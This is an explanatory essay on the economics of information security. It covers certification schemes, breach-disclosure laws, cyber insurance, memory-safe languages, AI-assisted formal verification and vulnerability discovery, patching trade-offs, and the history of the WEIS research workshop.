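| Who acts | What criminals must replace | What that costs them |
|---|---|---|
| Internet provider | An infected machine | About 20 cents in Western countries, 1 cent or less in Asia |
| Registrar | A website name | Often less than $1, and a few minutes |
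| Seller's bank | An account for card payments | Days or weeks without sales, and perhaps more than $1 million in withheld revenue |

By this measure payments are by far the best of the three. A provider that cleans up 10,000 Western machines costs the botnet's owner only about $2,000, probably less than the provider spent. So the case for clean-up has to rest on the harm those machines would have done, and on the possibility that enough providers acting together would make vulnerable machines scarce. But criminals can't move an infected camera to a more tolerant provider. They can only look for another camera, and few of the cameras that quarantined customers cleaned seemed to catch Mirai again.

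A domain name can be worth much more than a dollar to criminals who can't easily direct people or infected machines to a replacement. A spammer can put a new name in the next email, but if malicious software receives instructions from only one website, suspending that site's name may cut the criminals off from every machine they have infected. Registrars may therefore be more useful against some botnets than against shops advertised by spam.

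How well payments work as a point of control depends on the buyers. Pill and software shops needed cards because ordinary Western customers wanted to pay that way, and some programmes tried Bitcoin around 2012 with little success. But ransomware victims want their files back and will pay however the criminals tell them to. The criminals usually ask for cryptocurrency, so there is no seller's bank to complain to, and the nearest equivalent is the exchange where they turn the money into dollars.

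## Whether certificates, disclosure and insurance can reveal good security

In Akerlof's model of the used-car market, good cars disappear because buyers can't recognise them. By the same reasoning, anything that reliably reveals security should help careful firms charge more and take business from careless ones. Governments and companies have tried certificates from independent testers, laws requiring firms to announce breaches, and insurance premiums that rise with risk.

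### Certificates that the vendor pays for

In the 1980s the US government tested computers itself, using engineers at the National Security Agency. The criteria, known as the Orange Book, grew out of the 1972 Air Force study. The agency was responsible for protecting the secrets those computers would hold, so it had little reason to pass a weak one. But Anderson and Fuloria explain in *Certification and Evaluation* that a vendor needed a government sponsor to enter the process and often waited two to three years, so certified products lagged well behind the rest of the market.

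After the Cold War, an international scheme called the Common Criteria replaced the Orange Book. The vendor now usually hires a government-licensed commercial laboratory, and a government body issues the certificate based on the laboratory's report. Ross Anderson called vendor payment a "pernicious innovation" because it encourages vendors to shop around for the laboratory that asks the fewest questions, charges the least or finishes soonest.

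Suppose a certificate brings a vendor $300,000 in extra profit. Certification by a strict laboratory costs a careful vendor $200,000 in fees and staff time, and a careless one $500,000 because it has to fix its product first. Only the careful vendor applies, so buyers can use the certificate to tell the two apart. Now a lenient laboratory opens that costs either vendor $150,000. The careless vendor applies, and the careful one switches to the lenient laboratory because buyers see the same certificate either way. Buyers can then no longer use the certificate to identify the careful vendor.

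Governments were supposed to prevent this by withdrawing the licences of bad laboratories. Murdoch, Bond and Anderson (2012), in *How Certification Systems Fail*, knew of no government that had done so, and reported that laboratories with high standards complained of losing business. Anderson and Fuloria give an example of why governments hesitate. In the late 1990s Britain and Germany thought that France's proposed design for digital tachographs, which record how long lorry drivers have been driving, was insecure. The French wrote requirements that suited their own industry and had an English laboratory evaluate the design against them. Britain could not object without undermining confidence in a laboratory it had licensed, so it gave way.

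Murdoch and colleagues also describe a terminal on which shoppers typed their card PINs. According to Anderson and Fuloria, the requirements set a minimum cost of $25,000 for tampering with one, but researchers managed it by cutting a small hole in the case and hooking a paperclip onto a wire. The banks' trade association described such terminals as "Common Criteria evaluated". A licensed laboratory had evaluated this one, but no government body had certified it, and the association kept the laboratory's name secret, so nobody could threaten its licence.

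The American scheme has since reduced the room for leniency. Every product in a category must now meet the same requirements and pass the same prescribed tests (Patel 2026, *SoK*). But nobody can prescribe how to find an unknown flaw, so that search still depends on the evaluator's skill and remaining time, and the vendor still chooses the evaluator. Patel, a former evaluator, adds that a certificate covers one version in one configuration, so an owner who installs a security patch may end up running an uncertified version.

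Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023), in *sec-certs*, used software to match 5,356 Common Criteria certificates with a US government database of known flaws. They found at least one flaw for 362 of the certified products. Leaving out smartcards, whose flaws rarely reach the database, products that had passed more demanding evaluations had about as many flaws as the others (a correlation of −0.02), but somewhat less severe ones (−0.28). The second result is mildly encouraging, though products at higher levels may differ in other ways. The study didn't include uncertified products, so it can't show whether certified ones are safer.

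About 41% of the flaws were already public when the product received its certificate. Some may have been in features that the evaluation left out. But one vendor took three years after certification to fix three flaws that had been public beforehand.

Vendors interviewed for *How Do Organizations Seek Cyber Assurance?* (2022) said they sought certificates partly because governments require them for some purchases. Certification therefore changes what vendors do, but the evidence that it makes their products more secure is much weaker.

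### Privacy seals and device labels

Websites can buy seals that are supposed to show they treat visitors well. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, checked the sites behind them, using data from a company called SiteAdvisor on about half a million popular sites. SiteAdvisor's software gave each site a fresh email address and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed the programs that sites offered and looked for spyware. (Edelman was on the company's advisory board.)

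| Sites | Number | Untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| With a TRUSTe seal | 924 | 5.4% |
| Without a TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 2.5% |
| With a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 1.0% |

Sites with the best-known seal, TRUSTe, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. Some of the gap might arise because certified sites tend to be more complicated and so have more ways to fail. But certified sites still did worse when Edelman compared only sites that offered downloads or asked for email addresses.

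TRUSTe relied largely on sites' own accounts of their practices, and charged them up to $7,999 a year. It had revoked only two certificates in ten years, and had concluded that none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 required a member to change anything. TRUSTe (2006) replied to an early version of the study that 12% of applicants failed and that all the others had to make changes before they passed. Both accounts could be accurate, because TRUSTe checked sites against its own privacy rules, which didn't limit how much email a site could send. But a visitor who saw the seal would probably have expected it to rule out spyware.

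BBBOnLine's stricter seal did better, but the evidence is weak. Edelman found three untrustworthy sites among its 287 members, compared with about seven expected at the rate for sites without the seal. A gap that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. The scheme also attracted few members and later closed to new applicants, much as the strict laboratory in the example lost its customer.

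Governments have more recently turned to labels for connected devices such as cameras and routers. *Understanding Cyber Market Failures* (Healey, Kaplan and McNeill, 2025) lists Britain, Singapore and the United States as having adopted them. Labels should work best for facts that are easy to check, such as whether each device has its own password and how long the maker will supply updates, because a lenient tester can't easily misreport these facts. Healey and colleagues hope labels will help buyers make informed choices, but cite no evidence that any label has changed what people buy or what manufacturers build.

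### Laws that make firms announce breaches

Unlike applying for a seal, reporting a breach is a legal duty. California's notification law was the first in the United States, and 45 states had one by the end of 2009. If an unauthorised person obtains customers' names along with, for example, their credit card numbers, the firm must tell those customers, though some states make an exception if harm is unlikely. The customer's state determines which law applies, so an Oregon shop must follow Californian law for its Californian customers.

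Breach disclosure laws could reduce identity theft in two ways. Customers who receive a letter about a breach can protect themselves, for instance by blocking new loans in their name. And firms may improve their security to avoid the expense and embarrassment of sending the letters.

*Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) estimates that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1% on average. The researchers used identity-theft complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009, because the laws bring more breaches to light and so make before-and-after breach counts misleading. States adopted their laws at different times, so the researchers could compare changes in states that had just adopted one with changes in states that hadn't. They also allowed for differences in income, unemployment and other fraud. An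 earlier version, with data only up to 2007, found a reduction of about 2%, according to Schneier's *State Data Breach Notification Laws*.

The complaints cover every kind of identity theft. If the 6.1% cut applies to all identity theft, the laws prevented about a sixth of the thefts that breaches cause. But breaches caused at most 35% of the thefts whose cause was known, so a 6.1% cut in only the thefts caused by breaches would reduce the total by about 2%. Identity theft cost Americans about $56 billion in 2005, so even a 2% reduction would be worth about $1 billion a year if the prevented thefts were typical.

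It is fairly plausible that the laws caused the fall. Romanosky and colleagues found no sign that states with more identity theft adopted them sooner, a pattern that could have distorted the comparison. The estimate might be too low, since people who receive a letter may be more likely to notice a theft and complain. However, the study can't separate the effect of firms' precautions from that of customers' precautions, so it is only weak evidence that firms improved their security. The effect may also vary widely between states. Kesari notes in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* that the laws differ in whom firms must tell, who can enforce them and how likely harm must be before firms must notify anyone.

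### Do customers and investors punish breached firms?

Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, tested whether disclosure does firms much harm. In September 2014 news broke that criminals had stolen 56 million card numbers from Home Depot, an American hardware chain. The researchers obtained one bank's records of debit-card purchases at 302 Home Depot stores over 20 weeks. They compared the 188 stores that had a Lowe's, Home Depot's main rival, within three miles with the 114 that didn't, reasoning that angry customers could switch more easily if a Lowe's was nearby.

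The study found no difference in sales after the announcement, and suggested that notification laws may be ineffective. But the sales estimate is too imprecise to rule out a fall of about 15% at the stores near a Lowe's. The number of visits is a better guide, and makes a fall of more than about 5% unlikely. Home Depot's customers may also have had little reason to leave, since banks refund most card fraud. A firm that leaks medical records might lose more customers.

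Investors react a little more. An event study compares a company's share price when news breaks with the price expected from the wider market's movements. Romanosky and colleagues cite a 2006 event study by Acquisti and others, which found that share prices fell by an average of 0.6% on the day a firm disclosed a privacy breach, or $60 million for a company worth $10 billion. The fall soon faded, so shareholders who didn't sell lost little. A 2004 study by Cavusoglu and others found a fall of about 2.1%. These results fit the modest falls in the review that Moore cites.

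Larger reactions might change firms' behaviour. Romanosky and colleagues cite a study of American factories that had to publish their toxic emissions, in which the firms whose shares fell most later cut their emissions most. They also cite a study in which disclosing restaurants' hygiene quality led to better inspection scores and fewer cases of food poisoning. Diners can use a hygiene grade to choose where to eat, whereas a breach letter arrives after the customer has handed over the data.

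Since 2023 American public companies have also had to disclose serious security incidents to investors and describe each year how they manage the risk, as Healey and colleagues note. The annual description could be more useful than news of a breach, because it also covers firms that have been lucky enough to avoid one. But it will reveal little if every company writes much the same thing.

### Insurance that rewards good security

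An insurer loses money if it misjudges a customer's security, so it has a stronger reason to check than a laboratory that the vendor pays. Insurers have supported safety checks before. In the nineteenth century, when steam boilers kept exploding, insurers and others devised boiler certification, and Underwriters Laboratories, founded in 1894, began by testing products such as fire doors for the insurance industry.

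Suppose a firm has a 5% yearly chance of a $1 million breach, and a precaution costing $20,000 a year would cut it to 2%. An insurer that can tell whether the firm has taken the precaution might charge $50,000 without it and $20,000 with it, so taking it would save the firm $10,000 a year after paying for it. If the insurer can't tell and charges everybody $35,000, the precaution doesn't lower the firm's premium. Without insurance, the firm would have bought the precaution to reduce its expected losses. Insurance can therefore make security worse when insurers can't measure it, a problem known as moral hazard.

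Insurers struggle to measure a firm's security. They rely mostly on its industry, size and revenue, and on questionnaires about its security, according to *Entity-Specific Cyber Risk Assessment using InsurTech Empowered Risk Factors* (2025). The answers can be imprecise because, for example, many firms approve one IT budget and can't say how much of it goes to security. The answers are also hard to link to later losses, partly because firms hide many of their losses. The study uses 527 other indicators from outside data, including some that an attacker could also see.

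Insurers can act more directly by refusing cover to firms that lack particular defences. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* notes that contracts increasingly include such requirements, along with help in preventing attacks. Setting a requirement takes less data than setting an accurate price, since the insurer only has to know that the defence is worth having.

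The recent evidence comes mainly from loss ratios, the share of premiums that insurers pay out in claims and related costs. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), an article about insuring AI developers, reports that cyber insurers' loss ratios jumped in 2020 and 2021 and that insurers quickly raised their prices. Loss ratios and prices have since returned to earlier levels, and the business is profitable. This shows that insurers can stay in business, but they could do so by charging careless firms enough to cover their losses.

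*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) acknowledges that scholars mostly doubt that cyber insurers improve security, but offers some evidence that they can. Among the 20 largest American cyber insurers, the best quarter consistently had loss ratios more than 20% below the market's. The paper argues that pricing alone can't explain the gap, and credits careful choice of customers, compulsory defences and advice. But in any year some insurers will do best by luck, so the gap is much stronger evidence if the same insurers usually do best. And an insurer that only turns careless firms away improves its own results without making anyone safer. A better test would count breaches at similar firms before and after an insurer imposed a requirement.

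Insurance can also encourage crime. A ransomware gang that knows its victim has $2 million of cover can demand more than the victim could otherwise afford. Even an accurate premium reflects only the losses that the insurer covers, so preventing customers' losses lowers a firm's premium only if the law makes the firm liable for them.

Of the three, only breach notification has good evidence that it reduced harm, and the effect was probably small. Careless firms can't avoid it or choose a lenient certifier, as they can with seals. Insurance could do more to change what firms do before a breach, but probably only where insurers require specific defences and firms are liable for much of the harm. Certificates seem most likely to help when the people who rely on them choose the tester, as the American government did with the Orange Book, though it waited years for the results.

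## What happens to security when the technology gets cheaper

Certificates, breach laws and insurance change how much a firm gains from protecting itself. Sometimes protection gets cheaper while that gain stays the same. If technical limits keep systems insecure, security should then improve. If it doesn't, weak incentives are probably the obstacle.

If breaches fell as security got cheaper, that wouldn't show that incentives didn't matter, because cheaper security can reduce breaches even where incentives are bad. In the Gordon–Loeb examples, better tools were enough to make a firm start spending on security even though it bore only a quarter of the loss.

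### Languages that prevent memory errors

A running program keeps its data in memory, a long row of numbered slots. A *memory error* happens when the program reads or writes a slot it shouldn't, for example past the end of a list or in space it has already released for another use. The stack overflow that Ross Anderson discussed is one kind. In the programming languages C and C++, programmers have to avoid these errors themselves. *Memory safety*, an Android guide, attributes over 60% of Android's high-severity vulnerabilities and millions of crashes that users noticed to memory errors.

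*Memory-safe* languages prevent nearly all memory errors. Java, released in 1995, checks each access as the program runs and releases memory automatically. This makes programs slower and less predictable, which is acceptable for most business software but usually not for the core of an operating system. Rust, whose first stable version came out in 2015, leaves most of this work to the compiler, which rejects code that breaks its rules. Memory-safe languages have therefore been practical for most programs for decades, but for operating systems for only about a decade.

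Google began writing new Android code in Rust and left most of the old code alone. Until 2022 its programmers added far more C++ than Rust, but in 2025 Rust was slightly ahead. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Android's memory-safety vulnerabilities fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that their share of all Android vulnerabilities fell from over 70% in 2019 to under 20% in 2025. Since the number fell too, the share did not fall just because other flaws became more common.

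This can work without rewriting old code because people gradually find the flaws in it. Suppose a system has 1,000 flaws and people find 18% of them each year, the rate implied by OpenBSD data. If new code adds 180 flaws a year, the total stays at 1,000. If it adds almost none, about 370 are left after five years.

Vander Stoep estimates that Android's Rust code has 0.2 memory flaws per million lines, compared with about 1,000 for its C and C++ code. The Rust estimate is based on one flaw in five million lines, which Google caught before release. Rust code is young, and flaws can take years to surface. But even if 99% of the Rust flaws were still undiscovered, the rate would be 20 per million lines, a fiftieth of the rate for C and C++. About 4% of the Rust code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where the compiler checks less. If those 200,000 lines had as many flaws per line as the C and C++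 code, they would contain about 200, but only one has been found in all the Rust code.

Rust also seems to take less work than C++. Google's reviewers spent about 25% less time on Rust changes, and its programmers undid medium and large ones about a quarter as often. Vander Stoep compared changes of similar size, made by overlapping groups of programmers. The C++ changes may still have been harder, since more of them probably touched old, tangled code.

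Some other firms moved to Rust early. Mozilla sponsored its development, and Microsoft and Amazon use it. If safer code is also cheaper, one likely reason others waited is that the costs come first. Vander Stoep suspects that review times improved between 2023 and 2024 because the Android team had become better at Rust. Suppose making Rust work alongside a firm's old code costs $5 million, and the switch then saves 5% of its programming costs. A firm that spends $200 million a year on programming would recover the money in six months, while one that spends $2 million would need 50 years. Google has since published its Rust training, which should make the switch cheaper for others.

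Google also benefited in ways that many vendors wouldn't. It maintains Android for years, so it pays for much of the repair work itself, and customers notice crashes even though they can't judge security. If incentives explain insecurity, the last firms to switch should be those that can leave both repairs and losses to their customers. Google's figures can't test that because they cover only one company.

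The Android figures are good evidence for the technical account, because a class of flaws shrank once a practical tool arrived, without any change in liability. SQL injection is the counterexample, since it is still common even though its remedy is old and cheap.

### Proofs that a program cannot fail

In 1972 the Air Force's panel wanted a security kernel small enough to test completely. The makers of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, later went further and wrote a computer-checked proof that its code meets its specification. Building seL4 took about two person-years and proving it correct took about 20, according to *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026). At $200,000 a person-year, the proof would have cost $4 million, far more than volunteers could spend on a free program.

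In October 2026 Anthropic and a partner company, Theorem, announced that Anthropic's AI model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use (Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026)). The proofs do not cover everything a library can do.

Anthropic and Theorem started from *fuzz tests*, short programs that feed a library many random inputs and watch for crashes. Many open-source projects already had these tests. Anthropic and Theorem combined each library with a test into a single program, and Claude proved that the program always finishes normally on any input smaller than 64 megabytes, with no memory errors or failures of the test's own checks. They did this for 239 tests. Ordinary testing could not have tried every input, because there are more than 2^500,000,000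 possible inputs of that size.

A separate program called Rocq checks every step of Claude's proofs, which typically run to about 600,000 lines each, so nobody needs to read them or trust Claude. Claude found hundreds of real bugs, including some that only inputs of tens of megabytes would trigger. When it found one, it patched the library and proved the patched version instead.

The proofs are for RISC-V processors. Most PCs and servers use x86, which is harder to model, though fixing a bug in a library's source code fixes it on both. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reported a proof covering an entire x86 program eight days after Anthropic's announcement. Anthropic and Theorem's method also doesn't cover faulty hardware or programs that do several things at once, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации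 существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

Lim and colleagues raise a more basic problem, which they illustrate with an invented library that lets a program read a document in pieces. A program reads 40 bytes of a 64-byte document and then asks for 40 more, although only 24 remain. The library compares the request with the document's full length rather than with what is left, so it also returns 16 bytes of memory past the document's end. The fuzz test reads only once, so a correct proof that the test never crashes does not rule out this bug.

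Their remedy is to write tests that try every legal way of using a library, so that a proof would protect every program that uses it properly. They have released such tests for 29 libraries as challenges, because proving them is harder. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected AI to make proofs much cheaper, and said an AI's mistakes would do no harm because the checker would reject them. This was right about the proofs, but a checker can't tell whether anyone has chosen the right thing to prove. That choice is easier when there is a written standard, which most software lacks. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a common compression format, follows the published standard.

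Formal verification has clearly become cheaper. The Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* reports that an automatic tool verified 11,970 functions in Rust's standard library, about ten times what fifteen months of manual work had produced. It is too early to know whether break-ins will fall as a result. Even if proofs were free, people might not adopt the verified code, an obstacle that astrangeattractor lists in *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*

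### Finding flaws, and then fixing them

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding vulnerabilities. Within a month the organisations had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in their own software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Several said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older model.

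Anthropic also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. The table shows how far the findings had progressed by 22 May. Most of its data comes from Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*.

| Flaws of all severities | Number |
|---|---|
| Suspected by the model | 23,019 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 1,900 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 1,726 |
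| Reported to the projects' maintainers | 1,596 |
| Fixed | 97 |

Anthropic sent 1,129 of the reports unchecked because the maintainers had asked for them that way. Maintainers had fixed 6% of all the reported flaws and 14% of the serious ones (75 of 530). In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) found it suspicious that so few had been patched and objected that Anthropic hadn't released the details. VulnCheck, a security company, later found that Anthropic and the maintainers had often given the same flaw different severity ratings, and that 18 of the flaws were already fixed when Anthropic reported them.

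The figure is low partly because maintainers usually get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and many reports were only weeks old. But some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down, even though the 281 projects concerned had received fewer than six reports each on average. These maintainers were also dealing with large numbers of worthless bug reports that other people had generated with AI.

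Firms repairing their own code were much quicker. Customers of an Anthropic security product used a less capable model to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. These firms had paid staff and could change the code without asking anyone, whereas open-source maintainers are often volunteers. Open-source fixes are slow partly because the people who benefit don't pay for them. Suppose a fix takes a volunteer two days, worth $1,000, and saves each of 10,000 businesses $5. The fix is worth $50,000 in total, but no single business would pay $1,000 to save $5. A shared fund could pay for it. Anthropic has formed a partnership with one project that helps maintainers handle reports.

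Finding bugs will probably get even cheaper. Memory-safe languages and proofs that a program never crashes miss most *logic bugs*, in which a program runs without crashing but does the wrong thing, such as showing one customer another's bill. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways to find them with AI, and the simplest worked best.

### Installing the fixes

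Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities in November 2026, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). Microsoft bundles many fixes into each update, so customers didn't have to install 1,200 separate updates. But each update changed far more code than before, and customers still had to check that their own systems would keep working. A security executive told the newspaper that emergency patches often go into core systems within hours, without full testing.

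That month, large systems failed at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency, according to *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press report by Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026). The aviation failure grounded flights across the United States for more than four hours. The companies and the government found no evidence of a cyberattack.

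Hurried patching clearly explains only one of the outages. In October, AI helped find serious flaws in PHP, a language that many websites run on, and organisations rushed to update. The US director of national intelligence said that some NSA systems failed to restart after that patching, though the agency called the work scheduled maintenance. Microsoft traced its outage partly to a defect in a network fix that it had begun installing in the summer. It said AI hadn't caused the outage but didn't say what the fix was for.

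Outages give owners a sensible reason to wait. Another reason is that criminals never use most flaws. Of the 100,000 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026, researchers knew of 1,363 that attackers had used, or 1.4%. The true share must be higher, since some attacks go unnoticed and others haven't happened yet.

Suppose that installing a patch immediately has a 0.5% chance of causing a $60,000 outage, which costs the owner $300 on average. There is a 1.4% chance that criminals will use the flaw and, if they do, a 2% chance that they will break into this owner's system and cost the owner $1 million. Waiting then costs the owner $280 on average, so the owner waits. If a break-in would also cost the owner's customers $1 million, waiting costs $560 on average in total, and the owner should install the patch immediately.

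If the owner knows that criminals are already using the flaw, waiting costs it $20,000 on average, so even a selfish owner should act immediately. Yet Verizon found that organisations were slow to patch such flaws. Some of the unpatched machines may have been out of attackers' reach. For the rest, the delays are hard to justify financially, and suggest either that other people bear much of the loss or that organisations can't keep up with patching.

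### Attackers get the tools too

Grantham-Philips and colleagues quote Justin Cappos, a security professor at New York University, who thinks AI is better at exploiting bugs than at fixing them. The Straits Times quotes Anne Neuberger, a former White House security official, who thinks AI helps defenders more than attackers. Ross Anderson's example of Paddy, who attacks in his spare time, and Brian, who defends with 10,000 times as many testing hours, helps show when each view might be right, starting with the case where AI speeds up both searches equally.

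| Speed of both searches | Bugs Paddy finds in a year | Of these, bugs Brian has missed |
|---|---|---|
| As before | 1 | 1 |
| 10 times faster | 10 | 9 |
| 100 times faster | 100 | 37 |
| 1,000 times faster | 1,000 | 0.05 |

Faster tools help Paddy at first, because Brian still misses most of the bugs. Eventually Brian finds nearly all of them, and Paddy has nothing left to use. The numbers are invented, so we can't use them to work out how far along this path the real world is, but the example shows why danger could rise before it falls.

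They also show why it helps to give defenders the tools first. If Brian's search alone were 100 times faster, the chance that he had missed Paddy's one bug would fall from 99% to 37%. Anthropic expected other companies to have equally capable models soon, so this advantage could only be temporary.

The last column assumes that owners install every fix. If they install none, Paddy can use all 1,000 bugs in the last row. Delaying installation is also getting more dangerous, because attackers now use AI to analyze patches and find the flaws they fix, as Google reported in November.

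### Which step is now the slowest

| Step | Who pays | How often | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw | Vendors, security firms and AI developers | Once | More than 10,000 serious flaws in a month |
| Fixing it | The vendor's staff, or volunteers | Once | Two weeks on average for serious flaws |
| Installing the fix | Every owner | Once per owner | Median of 43 days in 2025 |

By May 2026, checking and fixing flaws had replaced finding them as the slowest step for volunteer projects. For software from large companies, the slowest step is now probably installing fixes, because a vendor writes a fix once but thousands of owners have to install it. The evidence for this is weaker, since Verizon's median predates the wave of AI discoveries and covers only flaws that criminals were already using. The two-week average is also probably too low, because it leaves out fixes that were still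 unfinished.

The technical account explains well why flaws go unfound. Large companies with good engineers and a reputation to protect had missed thousands of serious flaws until better tools arrived. It explains less well why flaws go unfixed or fixes go uninstalled, though fixing and testing also take skill. The incentive account would predict both problems, because volunteers aren't paid to fix flaws and owners weigh their own outages against other people's losses. The tolerance account is right that owners can safely leave many flaws alone, but it doesn't justify leaving the ones that criminals are using.

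If installation is the slowest step, making patches safer to install will help more than finding more flaws. Vendors could test updates on more kinds of system and make them easy to undo, but they have little reason to spend much on this while customers bear most of the cost of outages caused by updates. August and Tunca propose that vendors share the cost of patching, which would give them a reason to spend more.

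## How security economics grew into a research community

August and Tunca's proposal comes from a research community that hardly existed in 2000. Its founders were engineers, economists and business scholars who had been working on parts of the same problem, often without knowing of one another.

### Before there was a field

In 1991 the US National Research Council published a report on computer security with a chapter on why the security market hadn't worked well. Ross Anderson came to the subject through his 1993 study of cash machine fraud, which left him puzzled that American banks, which bore more of the losses, spent less on security than British banks. net.wars also lists Adams and Sasse's 1999 study of passwords among the early signs of the field.

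In May 2000 Anderson had dinner with the economist Hal Varian, and he recalled in 2012 that they kept talking in Varian's car for about an hour afterwards. Varian thought the puzzle was a case of moral hazard, since the law shielded British banks from losses. Anderson was finishing a textbook, *Security Engineering*, and increasingly found that incentives connected its case histories. His publisher let him turn the economic material into a separate paper, "Why Information Security is Hard". The paper drew a larger audience at a conference in October 2001 than at another that December, where about 17 people heard him present it.

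Others were reaching similar conclusions. Schneier (2006) wrote in *Economics and Information Security* that he and Anderson seemed to have come upon the idea independently. Jean Camp and Catherine Wolfram at Harvard had proposed treating vulnerabilities as externalities that people could trade, much as factories trade permits to pollute. Gordon and Loeb were studying security as a business decision at the University of Maryland. Camp, in *The State of Economics of Information Security*, described the field's start as "nearly simultaneous and completely uncoordinated" at four institutions. The fourth was Carnegie Mellon, where researchers had proposed using risk assessments to guide security spending.

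### The first workshop

Varian and Anderson used a search engine to find isolated articles that applied economics to security, then invited the writers to a meeting. Hettinga (2002), in *Workshop on Economics and Information Security*, forwarded the invitation to a cryptography mailing list. In it, the organisers asked whether people spent too little or too much on keeping hackers out. They limited attendance to about 35 to keep the event informal, and applicants had to send a position paper of one or two pages. They also wanted people from insurance, corporate risk management and the police.

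The Workshop on Economics and Information Security met at Berkeley on 16 and 17 May 2002, with sessions on topics including metrics, optimal investment and liability. Camp proposed a market in vulnerabilities. Alessandro Acquisti argued that markets might fail to protect privacy partly because people don't foresee the harm from giving their data away. Gordon and two colleagues studied groups of firms that share information about attacks, and concluded that such groups are worth having even when some members are dishonest.

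Attendance doubled the next year. Anderson gave some of the credit to the row over Trusted Computing, the plan to put security chips in PCs. Microsoft took the criticism seriously enough that one of its top executives flew out to debate it, and the manager in charge of the project gave a keynote at the 2003 workshop. Anderson thought the attacks of 11 September 2001 also helped, because the security industry that grew up afterwards gave economists plenty to criticise. By 2012 the workshop had over 100 attendees.

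### What held it together

Schneier on Security's *Economics of Information Security* illustrates the founding claim with hospital record systems. Administrators drew up the specifications, and the systems gave them plenty of help with billing but protected patients' privacy less well. The claim was easy to share between fields because economists could recognise the problem without knowing how the software worked, and engineers could supply more examples without knowing formal economics.

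The workshop also suited both economists, who publish mainly in journals that may refuse work that has already appeared elsewhere, and computer scientists, who publish mainly at conferences. According to WEIS's *Call for Papers*, the workshop has no refereed proceedings and no detailed formatting rules, and authors can later submit revised papers to a special issue of the *Journal of Cybersecurity*. The first four workshops were in the United States, but from 2006 to 2018 every third one was in Europe, according to WEIS's archives.

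The annual workshop let members turn disagreements into research. In 2004 Rescorla argued there that announcing flaws did more harm than good, because there were too many to exhaust this way. Rahul Telang replied that vendors wouldn't write patches at all without the pressure of disclosure. The dispute depended partly on whether bugs run out, so Ozment, then Anderson's student, collected bug reports and presented results in 2005. His later work with Schechter on OpenBSD came out of the same effort.

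Shared data on crime mattered more as criminals moved online. While the internet was restricted to academics, there were no real attackers to study, so security researchers planned for every attack they could imagine. In 2011 a subsidiary of the arms company BAE claimed that cybercrime cost Britain £27 billion a year, and the Cabinet Office endorsed the figure. Many people derided it, and the Ministry of Defence's chief scientific adviser asked Anderson and his colleagues for a more defensible estimate. The team they recruited included van Eeten, who had counted infected machines on internet providers' networks, and Stefan Savage, who had identified the banks that spammers used.

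The Rustock botnet sent about a third of the world's spam in 2010. It earned its operators about $3.5 million, while fighting spam cost the world about $1 billion, so Rustock's share of that cost was nearly $100 for every dollar it earned. Calculating this ratio required data on both earnings and costs. The Security Economics Laboratory's *Publications* page now links to public copies of many of the lab's datasets so that others can check the results.

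Surveys and textbooks brought in newcomers. Anderson and Moore published separate versions of one survey for general scientists, economists and security engineers. Camp considered Gordon and Loeb's 2005 textbook, together with a volume of workshop papers, enough for a university course. By 2024 the Cyber Security Body of Knowledge, a reference work for teaching, included a guide to the field by Moore.

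Security economics is still a small field. *Evolution of Cybersecurity Subdisciplines* (2025) counted the papers at two neighbouring conferences up to 2023: 402 at the Symposium on Usable Privacy and Security since 2005 (about 21 a year) and 651 at Financial Cryptography since 1997 (about 24 a year). The study doesn't cover WEIS, but the workshop accepted 16 papers in 2022 and 20 in 2026, so it is probably a little smaller than either.

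### The 25th workshop

The workshop returned to Berkeley in June 2026. The main lecture is now named after Anderson, who died in 2024, and Athey gave it on systemic risk. Camp and Acquisti, who had both presented in 2002, chaired sessions. The table compares the six lines of inquiry that Camp identified at the first workshop with the programme of the 25th workshop.

| Topic in 2002 | In 2026 |
|---|---|
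| Insurance | A session on insurance and risk management, and an industry panel |
| A market for vulnerabilities | One paper, on how organisations handle reports of flaws |
| Firms' security spending | Three papers, two of them using the Gordon–Loeb model |
| Privacy | A session of three papers |
| The individual's role | Mostly within the privacy papers |
| Software that stops people copying music and films | None |

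Part of the work on individuals had moved to a separate workshop on security and human behaviour, which Acquisti, Schneier and Anderson started in 2008 because they wanted more room for psychology. Liability had its own session in 2002 but appears in none of the 2026 titles, although Europe's new liability directive takes effect this month. It would be a pity if the field lost interest in liability just as evidence became available.

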